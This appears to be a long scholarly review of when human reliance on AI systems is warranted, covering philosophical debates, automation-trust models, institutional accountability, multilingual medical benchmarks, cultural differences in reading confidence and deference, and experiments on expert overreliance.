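One of her examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers identified the picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but might well miss an equally serious error that was less absurd.

Koskinen doubts that the scientist and the program could count as a single agent, with the human answering for both. A scientist who uses a familiar microscope without thinking about it can still explain to her colleagues how it works, or refer them to someone who can, but she can do neither with an opaque program. Koskinen accepts using such programs to suggest hypotheses that people then test by other means, and she does not tell scientists to give up other uses. She concludes that the usual account of why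 scientific results deserve belief does not cover what many scientists now do.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), Uwe Peters replies that Koskinen's standard is too demanding. He points out that much scientific AI is not opaque, and that simple, transparent models often match complex ones on well-structured data. More importantly, he rejects the idea that taking responsibility for something requires fully understanding it. Parents are responsible for a three-year-old whose brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could answer for a human scientist's conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He worries that Koskinen's view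 would excuse developers from responsibility for their systems.

The comparison with parents is weak. A father who pays for a broken window accepts liability, but this does not make his son's account of the accident good evidence. Koskinen makes a similar distinction in her rejoinder, which Peters quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen says that developers may be morally and even legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results. She adds that a researcher who sorts data should be able to explain her criteria on request, and that the user of an opaque classifier is unable to explain how it sorts.

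Peters's argument about human minds is better. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she saw and cite her training and record of accuracy. Her colleagues accept this, although no one can confirm that the plaques actually led to her diagnosis. Peters thinks an AI system supplemented with explanation tools could in principle offer much the same support. He also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so research using opaque AI might deserve somewhat less trust than other research but still deserve some.

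Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* offers a counterexample from practice: AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann argues that relying on an opaque system does not require anyone to understand it, but does require researchers whom others can trust to have established by experiment that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) replies that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding, which a community lacks if none of its members can explain a result. This is a fair point about science, but it matters less at the clinic, where the nurse wants to treat the patient correctly and can leave the theory of lung infections to others.

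### Does Goldberg's account answer her?

Goldberg's account applies in part to instruments that their makers don't fully understand. It ties the user's entitlement to what she may expect of the makers, and they can establish that an instrument is reliable without understanding everything inside it. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. They depend on clinical trials, blood tests and reports of side effects, and people at every stage are accountable for the testing and monitoring. Peters and Ortmann reach roughly the same conclusion.

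But testers can only look for failures that occur to them. A caretaker knows that a clock can stop, run slow, or show the wrong hour because someone forgot to change it, and can check for each of these. Nobody had thought to test image classifiers with psychedelic stickers until Brown and colleagues made one. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning, the technique behind most such systems, are new to philosophy. If he is right, makers cannot simply carry over the practices that work for clocks and microscopes.

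Koskinen's objection is strongest where results depend on value judgments. Someone has to decide how many healthy people a clinic should treat in order to miss fewer infections, and the maker of the X-ray program can set that threshold openly and defend it. But training may also have had effects that nobody chose, such as making the program quicker to recommend treatment for one ethnic group than for another. A tester will find this difference only if she thinks to compare the two groups. Until then, no one can take informed responsibility for it, because no one knows it exists.

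Goldberg's account also presupposes an established practice. The clinic's staff may be entitled to expect notice of an update, but they have little reason to think it will come if software companies seldom give it. Machines may also take over the upkeep. Marchal and colleagues warn that human experts might stop reviewing the work of AI agents, which could then shape shared knowledge with little oversight. They propose technical systems that record where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own capacities. In Goldberg's terms, these are attempts to engineer the environment before people come to depend on it.

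His account therefore supports relying on a narrow program that identifiable people test on relevant cases and monitor after each change. It gives much less support to relying on a system because it comes from a well-known company or because everybody else seems to use it.

### Models of trust in automation

Automation researchers studied trust because pilots and plant operators sometimes followed faulty machines and sometimes switched off good ones, and designers wanted to prevent both. The most influential model, from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance when a system is too complex for its operator to understand completely.

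Their model is a loop. An operator takes in information about a machine, forms beliefs about it, comes to trust it to some degree, forms an intention to use it, and then uses it or does not. What happens next gives her new information. Context matters at several points. In an organisation, colleagues tell her about a machine's reputation before she has used it. Culture affects what she expects of machines and of other people. The working environment can prevent her from acting on her trust, for example when she has no time to set the machine up, and can also change how well the machine works.

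The loop can keep people mistaken, because an operator who distrusts a machine does not use it and so may never see evidence that it works. If the clinic's nurses heard from a neighbouring clinic that the X-ray program was useless, they might leave it switched off for years while updates made it excellent.

Lee and See also ask whether trust is calibrated to what the machine can do, so their model separates two effects of context that the five-field model treats as one. Dust in the X-ray machine changes how far the nurses should trust its output, while a rumour changes only how far they actually trust it. Their model explains less about why a nurse's trust matches what the machine can do, so it would not distinguish a nurse who had checked from one who had guessed right.

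Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed later experiments in a 2015 paper, also called *Trust in Automation*, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload, mood and confidence in her own skill. Learned trust comes from what the operator has heard about a system and from using it. Hoff and Bashir also noted that circumstances affect how closely reliance follows trust. For example, a nurse with forty patients waiting may use a program she doubts.

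Learned trust has the best claim to be warranted, because experience of a system is the layer of trust most likely to change when the system does. But it requires feedback, which some settings provide much better than others. A driver finds out within minutes that a navigation app has picked a blocked road, while a nurse who sends a patient home on a program's advice may never find out whether the program was right.

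Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, bring in ideas from research on trust within organisations. That research holds that we judge others by their ability, their benevolence and their integrity, to which later work added predictability. To apply this to technology, Toreini and colleagues adopt three groups of qualities from Keng Siau:

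- Humane qualities concern the person who trusts, including her personality, past experience, cultural background and appetite for risk, and whether she can try the technology out.
- Environmental qualities include the nature of the task, the local education system, people's access to modern technology, culture, and whether institutions function normally and keep their commitments.
- Technological qualities concern whether a system performs well by an agreed measure, has clear limits, and can account for its results.

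The environmental group covers more of a person's surroundings than Lee and See's model does, but it mixes factors that bear on warrant with factors that do not. If the hospital's supplier has a record of keeping its commitments, that is a reason to trust its program, whereas a local habit of trusting anything modern is not. Both can lead people to perceive a technology as trustworthy, which is what mainly interests Toreini and colleagues.

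They also describe what the sociologist Brian Wynne called "as if" trust, in which people use a technology they do not fully trust because they see no alternative. An observer who counted users would mistake these people for ones who trust the technology. Under the decision rule, they may still be right to use it if their alternatives are bad enough.

### AI as an institution

The models above describe someone who knows that she is using a particular machine. *The Sanction of Authority* objects that most people instead encounter AI through systems such as bank software that scores their loan applications or employer software that sorts their job applications, often without their knowledge. Knowles and Richards conclude that members of the public are subject to AI more than they are users of it, and show where each of the usual stages of trust fails. People cannot form sound beliefs about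 dozens of systems they do not notice, or weigh risks they do not understand. Since they have no real way to refuse, their distrust does not punish a bad developer as a boycott would.

The paper appeared in 2021, before chatbots reached the public. Millions of people now consult language models deliberately, as Marchal and colleagues note, so many people use AI systems as well as being subject to their decisions. The argument still applies to the loan applicant, and in part to the chatbot user, who chose the product but cannot audit it.

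On this account, the public can trust the system of rules and enforcement around the companies. Knowles and Richards call this system "AI-as-an-institution". They take their view of institutions from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described three dimensions of social structure. *Signification* covers symbols that people know how to read, such as a doctor's white coat. *Legitimation* covers norms, which stay credible only if people see that breaking them has consequences. *Domination* covers the power to act, including a regulator's power over a company. Trust grows when the three fit together and suffers when any of them breaks down, for example when rule-breakers go unpunished.

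People learn about this system through its representatives. Most patients have never seen a medical licensing board at work, but they have met doctors who evidently take its rules seriously. Sociologists call such conduct "facework". AI has few equivalents. For example, no professional sits down with people to explain their credit scores, and the public has seldom seen anyone lose a licence over one.

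Knowles and Richards say that the public has good reason not to trust AI until there are structures that provide real accountability. This is a claim about whether trust is justified, which most models of trust in technology don't include. Knowles and Richards would rather fix the structures than change the public's attitude, and they want documentation that outsiders can audit.

The weak point in their theory is the step from real accountability to visible accountability. The theory explains trust by what people see, and people can see symbols of accountability without real accountability behind them. Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, had the job title and the consulting room, and her patients trusted an institution just as the theory describes. Under the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, institutional trust is warranted only if it would weaken when enforcement weakened. Scandals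 sometimes weaken trust in this way, but they can come too late, as Alemi's did.

### What the studies measure

Psychologists have pooled experiments to estimate how much context affects trust. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Peter Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's characteristics, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The environment had a moderate association, and the person's characteristics had little. Hancock's group later updated the analysis with newer studies. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues applied the same three categories to AI and found that features of the person, the system and the context all predicted trust.

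In the studies behind the 2011 result, "environment" largely means the task and the team, so the result does not show that surroundings in general matter less than the machine. An experimenter can easily vary how often a robot fails, but not the legal system her participants live under. If all the participants live under the same laws, in the same culture and with the same companies in charge, the experiment cannot detect any effect of these conditions, however large. The studies also measure trust, which can closely follow a robot's performance and still be far too high, as Ferrario and Loi observed of AI models.

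*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, the source of the opening physician example, found that the field has too few theoretical models fitted to particular contexts and relies heavily on exploratory methods.

Some experiments come closer to measuring warrant by recording whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a user may accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence or because a confident tone encouraged her to defer, and she gets the same score either way. The kind of experiment that Jacovi and colleagues recommend could distinguish these cases, provided the tone stayed constant.

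Karnatak and colleagues propose conditions for warranted reliance on generative AI in high-stakes work. The system must be accurate, and it must make its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it. The user must be able, in practice, to inspect and contest the basis of an output, which takes more than a list of citations. The system must also treat her as someone whose knowledge and experience count. Karnatak and colleagues consider all of these conditions necessary.

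This standard is stricter than Goldberg's, which would let a person rely on a well-kept instrument without being able to question it. The stricter standard seems right for a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents, since the answers vary in quality and nobody has checked the one she gets. It seems too strict for a narrow program with a long record on similar patients. A busy nurse using such a program gains little from a right to inspect each result, and more from knowing that a competent person inspects a sample every month.

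People can also rely more on a source they trust less, so measuring their trust can give the wrong prediction of which source they will use. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They based their trust on competence and expertise, but they relied on AI because it was convenient and anonymous and let them avoid the social downsides of asking a person.

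The interviews show that the students' surroundings steered them towards AI, but not whether they were right to rely on it. An expert who is hard to reach is a less valuable alternative, and under the decision rule, that favours the AI system. Embarrassment is also a real drawback of asking an expert, though probably a small one compared with a serious error on, say, a medical question. Judging whether AI served the students well would require comparing the answers they got with the ones the experts would have given.

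The table shows which of the five conditions each account covers. The natural environment is almost absent from these accounts. In the automation models, "environment" mostly means the task, the workplace and the institutions around it.

| Account | Conditions covered | Explains trust, justifies it, or both |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's barns | Natural environment, in the broad sense of what a person is likely to encounter | Justifies |
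| Goldberg | Culture (as social practices), knowledge, technology | Justifies |
| Koskinen | Knowledge, technology | Justifies |
| Lee and See | Culture, technology; power only as workplace organisation | Explains; justifies only by comparing trust with performance |
| Hoff and Bashir | Culture, knowledge, technology | Explains |
| Toreini and colleagues | Culture, knowledge, technology; power only as institutional assurances | Mostly explains |
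| *The Sanction of Authority* | Structural power, culture (as norms and symbols) | Both |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Knowledge, technology; power in whose experience counts | Justifies |

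## Culture and language

Most of the accounts above treat culture as an influence on how much people trust machines, but it also affects how much trust is warranted. A system may work less well in a person's language, or express doubt in words that she interprets differently than its makers expected. Her community may also have its own habits about when to defer and when to check, and its own view of whom a helper should serve.

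### Reliability in different languages

Suppose the clinic's nurses also ask a chatbot medical questions, some in English and some in Swahili. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 medical test items in each of nine languages, indicates how much the choice of language can matter. Many multilingual tests are machine translations of English ones, so a low score may reflect a bad translation rather than a weak model. For *HealMed*, two medical experts fluent in both languages reviewed every translated item and corrected it where necessary.

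Fourteen models were tested on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. Their average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

Models vary widely around these averages. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in three languages with less digital text (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in six with plenty, while three models specialised for medicine scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% overall, but Qwen lost 26.8 points and Gemma lost 9.7. A clinic with Zulu-speaking patients could not tell from the overall score which of the two to choose.

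Even a small gap in accuracy between languages can change whether reliance is warranted. With the clinic's payoffs in the decision rule, unchecked reliance is better than the treatment guideline only if the system is right more than 88% of the time. Suppose the chatbot is right 92% of the time in English, so that relying on it is worth 6, compared with 4 for the guideline. If its accuracy is 15 points lower in Swahili, relying on it in Swahili is worth −1.5. A loss of 1.9 points would leave the value at about 5, still better than the guideline, but a loss of 5.5 points would reduce it to about 3.3, which is worse.

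When ten of the models wrote free-text answers, an AI judge scored 10.3% of the English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% of the Swahili answers and 59.7% of the Zulu answers. The most common fault was wrong medical terminology, which affected 64.2% of the Zulu answers. GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both groups of languages.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages for RWS, a language-services company. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of the text on the web, but the disadvantage for languages with little text has shrunk with successive models. When asked to spot grammatical errors that linguists had chosen to be hard, models that translated competently often did little better than chance and tended to accept faulty sentences. Fluent text in a language is therefore weak evidence that a model has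 mastered it, although a reader may have little else to judge by.

### Local facts and local manners

A model can write good Swahili and still know little about life in a Kenyan district. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Four leading commercial models were 14.5 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional terms, than on widely documented regional facts. Part of this gap may come from how the categories were defined, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions partly by whether English reference works covered them.

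On these regional questions, the four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Most open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, did better in English. Whether it is better to ask in English therefore depends on the model, although Romanou and colleagues note that faulty translations could explain some of the difference. The language of a question also doesn't always identify the country it concerns. Prescription rules differ between countries that share a language, so a correct answer for one Spanish-speaking country may be wrong for another.

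*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' predictions with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking or flirting, in ten situations each. The models had to predict each society's average ratings. They underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and often misjudged which societies were stricter. Asking in the local language helped only a little. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers resembled their predictions for the United States more than those for almost any other country.

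Culture also varies within countries. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), models scored between 13.4% and 20.9% on a test of everyday cultural knowledge from different regions of India, and tended to give answers that suited central and northern India. Someone who grew up in Kerala would probably notice if a chatbot presented a northern wedding custom as a local one, but a newcomer, who has more reason to ask, would be less likely to notice.

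### How people read confidence

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer exam questions in five languages and add a phrase such as "I think it's" or "It's definitely" to each answer. Linguists had already found that Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and that German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. The models broadly followed these patterns. Most of GPT-4o's Japanese answers contained a hedge, while 80% of its Mandarin answers expressed certainty.

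The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 60 difficult trivia questions, half in each language, with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's...". For each question, the participant chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. Because the same people responded in both languages, a difference between languages was unlikely to come from their personalities or general attitudes to AI.

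People relied on confident wording most often in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied each language's rate of reliance by the share of GPT-4o's confident exam answers that were wrong, to estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer that sounded certain.

| Language | Relied on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
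| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, despite the extra hedging in Japanese. Japanese readers appear to give each hedge less weight, perhaps because hedges are so common.

The last column combines two separate experiments that asked different questions, so it is an estimate of people's mistakes, not a count. It also leaves out the hedged answers. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the other two models were no more accurate, so a reader who ignored the wording would have lost little. Readers risk being misled if they treat the wording as evidence of accuracy, because it is hardly a better guide than the polished interface in Jacovi and colleagues' example.

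A style that suits the user is sometimes a good reason to rely on a system. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants edited AI drafts of professional emails, and both groups kept most of the text. The Japanese participants kept slightly more when the draft was in an indirect style common in Japan, while the Americans showed no significant difference. An email has to suit its reader, so it is reasonable to keep more of a draft that does, whereas polite wording is not a good reason to believe a medical claim.

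### Deference and checking

Communities also differ in who checks a tool and who feels able to complain about it. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) cites research in which rural Namibians trusted decisions about technology made by neighbours they considered more skilled. The paper also cites evidence that people may keep their concerns to themselves out of regard for the group or because they believe their own standing is too low.

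Deference to senior colleagues can make a clinic more or less likely to discover that an AI system has gotten worse. Suppose an update makes the clinic's X-ray program less accurate, and each of its ten nurses independently has a 10% chance of noticing within a month. If everyone who notices speaks up, the chance that the clinic finds out is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If half of those who notice keep quiet out of respect for the senior nurse, it drops to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if the nurses leave the checking to a senior colleague who compares results carefully and has an 80% chance of noticing, the clinic is more likely to find out than if all ten paid a little attention and spoke up.

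The clinic would do even better if the junior nurses could also tell her what they had seen. An app that asks each user to report problems may collect few reports in a place where people take problems to an elder first, and its developer could wrongly conclude that users are satisfied.

### What people want a system to be loyal to

The paper by Amugongo and colleagues mainly reports a survey of 157 people who grew up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. It draws on the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who has pointed out that the words translated as "trust" do not quite match the English. The Yoruba *gbekele* means dependability, while the Tswana *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. Going by these translations, an engineer could test a program's dependability by counting its failures, but *tshepa* seems to require someone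 who has responsibilities.

Asked what trust meant to them, many of the survey's respondents used words familiar from AI policy, such as reliability and transparency, but tied them to honesty and good intentions. Several mentioned loyalty, or someone "having my back". One wrote that a trusted person who fails should give reasons and have a backup ready. Respondents tended to reject the idea that accurate results matter more than accountability.

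In Ewuoso's account of African communitarian ethics, trust is a two-way relationship. The person who trusts believes that the trusted person means well and will try to do what is expected, but need not be certain that he can. Being trusted holds him to a moral standard, which makes him vulnerable too. According to the survey paper, Western accounts also require evidence of competence.

Trust without proof of competence can work well between people. A healer who is loyal to her patients has reason to admit when she cannot treat an illness and to send them to someone who can, so her loyalty is indirect evidence that they will get decent care. A program's caring manner is not evidence of this kind, because it does not make the program more likely to recognise its limits. People who are used to trusting in this way need to place their trust in the doctors and developers behind an AI system, and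 those doctors and developers need to know how well the system works.

Respondents' trust in medical AI may partly reflect their relationships with local doctors. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 trusted AI that their local doctor or a national hospital used, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked elsewhere. The researchers suggest that "local doctor" may bring to mind someone with long-standing ties to the patient, and that people abroad may know more about racial discrimination in medicine.

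The survey's respondents cannot represent Africa as a whole, because the survey was in English, 90% of them had university degrees, and most had links to one of two workshops on trust and AI. They also disagreed about whether people have the right to live as they like regardless of their community's judgment. 55% of the Namibians agreed that people have this right and 83% of the Zambians disagreed, though some of the national groups were very small.

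Two of the same researchers have since turned these ideas into a proposal. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) criticise the European Union's framework and similar ones for treating trustworthiness as a property that developers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They regard trust as a moral relationship between people, mediated by the AI system, that carries duties of honesty and respect. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", all centred on long-term collaboration with communities. They also argue that tools for trustworthy AI should include a record of whom developers consulted and how those people's values shaped the system.

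A community that works with developers for years may learn what a system gets wrong and be able to insist on fixes, which would give its members better grounds for relying on it. But friendly meetings could also raise trust without improving the system. Community members can judge whether developers listen and keep promises, but they are unlikely to discover by themselves that a model is 20 points less accurate in their language. Finding that gap requires the kind of measurement that the proposal associates with compliance, so the relationship works best as an addition to audits.

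The demand for loyalty also appears outside Africa. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, 46% of people said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. Philosophical views on trusting machines don't divide neatly by culture either. *Beyond the algorithm* argues that the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, or trustworthiness, belongs to people, and that the wish to extend trust to machines comes largely from Western traditions. But *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses Western theories to argue that AI cannot be trusted.

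### AI projects outside the West

*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight projects in seven countries. The smallest was a farming chatbot in India with fewer than 500 users, and the largest was a health service that reached about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, partly by text message. The researchers interviewed ten developers and seven specialists in fields such as medicine and farming.

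Human effort mattered more for safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. Developers and field workers adapted the systems to local needs and oversaw their use, and specialists helped define what counted as a correct answer. Backing from an established institution influenced whether a project grew beyond a pilot. Safety depended on technical safeguards and human oversight, which Dennison and colleagues describe as "mediating trust".

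Such projects have to earn a community's trust and also limit it. A respected hospital can attract patients to a chatbot before anyone knows how good its answers are. The African survey cites researchers who studied face recognition in Mozambique and want AI systems to "dampen" the trust of vulnerable groups. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's answers gives patients a reason to use it and can tell them when to disregard it. The interviews were with people who built and ran the projects, so they provide more evidence of how the teams tried to make reliance safe than of how often users were right to rely on the systems.

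### Surveys and experiments across countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In advanced economies, 39% of people trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. People in emerging economies were also more likely to use AI regularly (80% against 58%) and to have had some training in it (50% against 32%).

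Together, these figures and the language tests don't establish that people trust AI most where it works worst. Many people in emerging economies speak languages that models handle well, and others may use English. Some have no doctor or lawyer nearby, which makes relying on AI easier to justify because the alternative is worse. The survey didn't measure which languages respondents spoke or used with AI, or whether they had access to such professionals.

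Attitudes toward AI can change quickly within a culture. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that concern about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. A change in Indian culture is unlikely to explain such a large rise in one year. Confidence in government may also matter. HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

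*From OECD to India* (Agrawal et al., 2023) found smaller differences between India and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In the experiment, 302 Indian and 351 OECD participants ran simulated missions, such as search and rescue. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose among three options, with advice from a human expert in one mission and an AI system in another.

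Indian participants rated the human expert's abilities somewhat higher than the AI's, while OECD participants favoured the AI. But each group followed the two advisors about equally often. The groups differed most on responsibility, with Indian participants far more willing to hold the AI, its programmer and its seller responsible for the outcome. The two groups were recruited through different websites, which could explain some of these differences.

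The experiment recorded what people did as well as what they said, but it could not measure whether they were right, because they were choosing between the best average result and the best chance of helping at least one person, and reasonable people can prefer either. The Melbourne survey comes closer to measuring this. It reports that two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, and that over half say AI has led them to make mistakes at work. But some of the unchecked output may have been reliable enough not to need checking. Researchers could test this directly by giving people in several countries the same tasks, in their own languages and with known answers, and counting how often they accepted good and bad advice.

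### Does a culture's standard settle what is warranted?

Suppose villagers follow a health chatbot because a respected elder has approved it, which is sufficient reason by local standards. The elder has never checked the chatbot, and it is wrong a third of the time in the village's language. Are the villagers right to rely on it?

A relativist would answer that warrant depends on a community's own standards and that the villagers have met theirs. The best argument for this view is that nobody can judge a standard without relying on standards of their own. Someone who condemns the villagers for ignoring test results is applying her own culture's respect for tests, and if she defends that respect by pointing to how well tests have predicted results, she is using the method she set out to defend. People also have a history of presenting local values as universal. The review *Whose responsibility?*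 describes how scholars have traced supposedly neutral principles of AI ethics, such as fairness and privacy, to Western liberal traditions centred on individual rights.

But the villagers' approval does not make the chatbot more accurate, and following custom does not protect a child who gets the wrong medicine. Relativism also makes it hard to explain how a community could discover that it was wrong. If a young villager notices that the chatbot's patients are not recovering, the relativist has to say she is mistaken about warrant until her neighbours change their standard. A relativist could reply that the village also cares whether its children get well, and that she is appealing to this older standard. This is plausible, but a relativist who says it concedes that what people currently accept may not be what their own aims require.

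A universalist would test reliance the same way everywhere, by asking whether the system performs well and whether the user's reasons for relying on it track its performance. The villagers fail this test, and so would a hospital in Zurich that bought the same chatbot on a salesman's word. There is some evidence that standards of knowledge differ less between cultures than their vocabulary might suggest. *On the Gettier Problem and Yoruba Epistemology* argues from the ordinary use of Yoruba words that a belief that is true by luck, such as a correct belief about the time based on a stopped clock, is not knowledge. Most Western philosophers agree. This agreement does not prove the standard correct, but it makes the standard harder to dismiss as a local habit.

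The trouble with the universalist's test is that what counts as "well" depends on a person's values. Suppose a health assistant is right 95% of the time and sends each result to the patient's family. Under the decision rule, with the clinic's payoffs, unchecked reliance is worth 7.5 and the alternative is worth 4. One patient thinks illness is a family matter and values the sharing at 2, so her total is 9.5. Another considers the sharing a betrayal and puts the harm at 8, so her total is −0.5. Only the first should use the assistant, although it is equally accurate for both and neither has made a mistake.

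This suggests a middle view, in which the same questions determine whether reliance is warranted everywhere, but the answers vary. Culture can help determine what a person wants from a system, how bad a failure would be for her, and who checks the system, but not how often the chatbot is right in her language or whether the elder would notice if it got worse. On this view, the villagers' deference is acceptable in principle, but they need an elder who checks the chatbot.

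Critics could object that adding up benefits and harms is itself a culturally specific way to think, and that loyalty should not be traded against accuracy. The middle view can allow for this by treating some demands as requirements that no gain in accuracy can offset. For instance, a person may refuse any assistant that serves advertisers, however accurate it is.

A harder objection is that the view becomes relativism if enough things count as inputs. The villagers might say they value following the elder for its own sake. That can be a good reason to act, since respect for elders may hold a village together, but it isn't evidence about medicine. A villager who knows the chatbot is often wrong and uses it anyway, out of respect, is acting on her own values. Her neighbour who takes the elder's approval as a sign that the answers are correct has a false belief about the chatbot, and local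 custom doesn't make that belief true.

Anyone who holds the middle view also has to decide whose values count when members of a community disagree, as the survey's Namibian and Zambian respondents did. The patient who wants to keep her results private may have a family that expects to see them. She would bear the harm of disclosure, so her view of it should count for more than local custom in deciding whether she is right to rely on the assistant.

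## What users and communities know

The village elder could approve the chatbot responsibly only if she checked it, which takes knowledge. She might know enough medicine to recognise a bad answer, or know which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong and look closely at those. Or she might look the answer up in a source that other people maintain, such as a drug reference.

In the decision rule, knowledge of the task lets a user catch more errors each time she checks. Knowledge of the system improves her estimate of p, the chance that the output in front of her is correct. A good shared record lowers k, the cost of a check, for everyone who can consult it.

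### Knowledge of the task

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

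Those differences can change the result of the decision rule. At the clinic, a check that catches every error is worth 8.8, and one that catches only some errors is worth proportionally less. A check by a reader who caught 45.5% of errors would be worth 4.0, and a check by one who caught 19.8% would be worth 1.7. If a video link cut the cost of a check from 6 to 3, it would be worth having the experienced reader check the program's output, but not the inexperienced one.

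The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. A system that is right 70% of the time would get ten images in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the opening run was decent evidence that the system was better than the one they then used. The experimenters in effect made the system worse without telling anyone, as a bad update might. The error rate was also higher than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures are better evidence of how expertise protects people than of how often radiologists go wrong at work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protected against following bad advice. In its simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds ratio was 0.09 for the more advanced trainees, though the sample was small.

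Experts sometimes abandon correct answers when an AI system gives a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, giving up a correct answer in about a third of these cases. Their accuracy still rose overall because the model corrected them more often than it misled them.

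People also ignore good advice. The field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found 46 conversations in which students disregarded a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly, and 13 in which they followed an incorrect one and answered wrongly. The difference may be partly because ChatGPT was mostly correct, which gave students more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

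### Knowing when the system is wrong

A user who cannot judge an answer herself may still sense when the system is likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions, from high school to professional level, and others saw trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see these probabilities.

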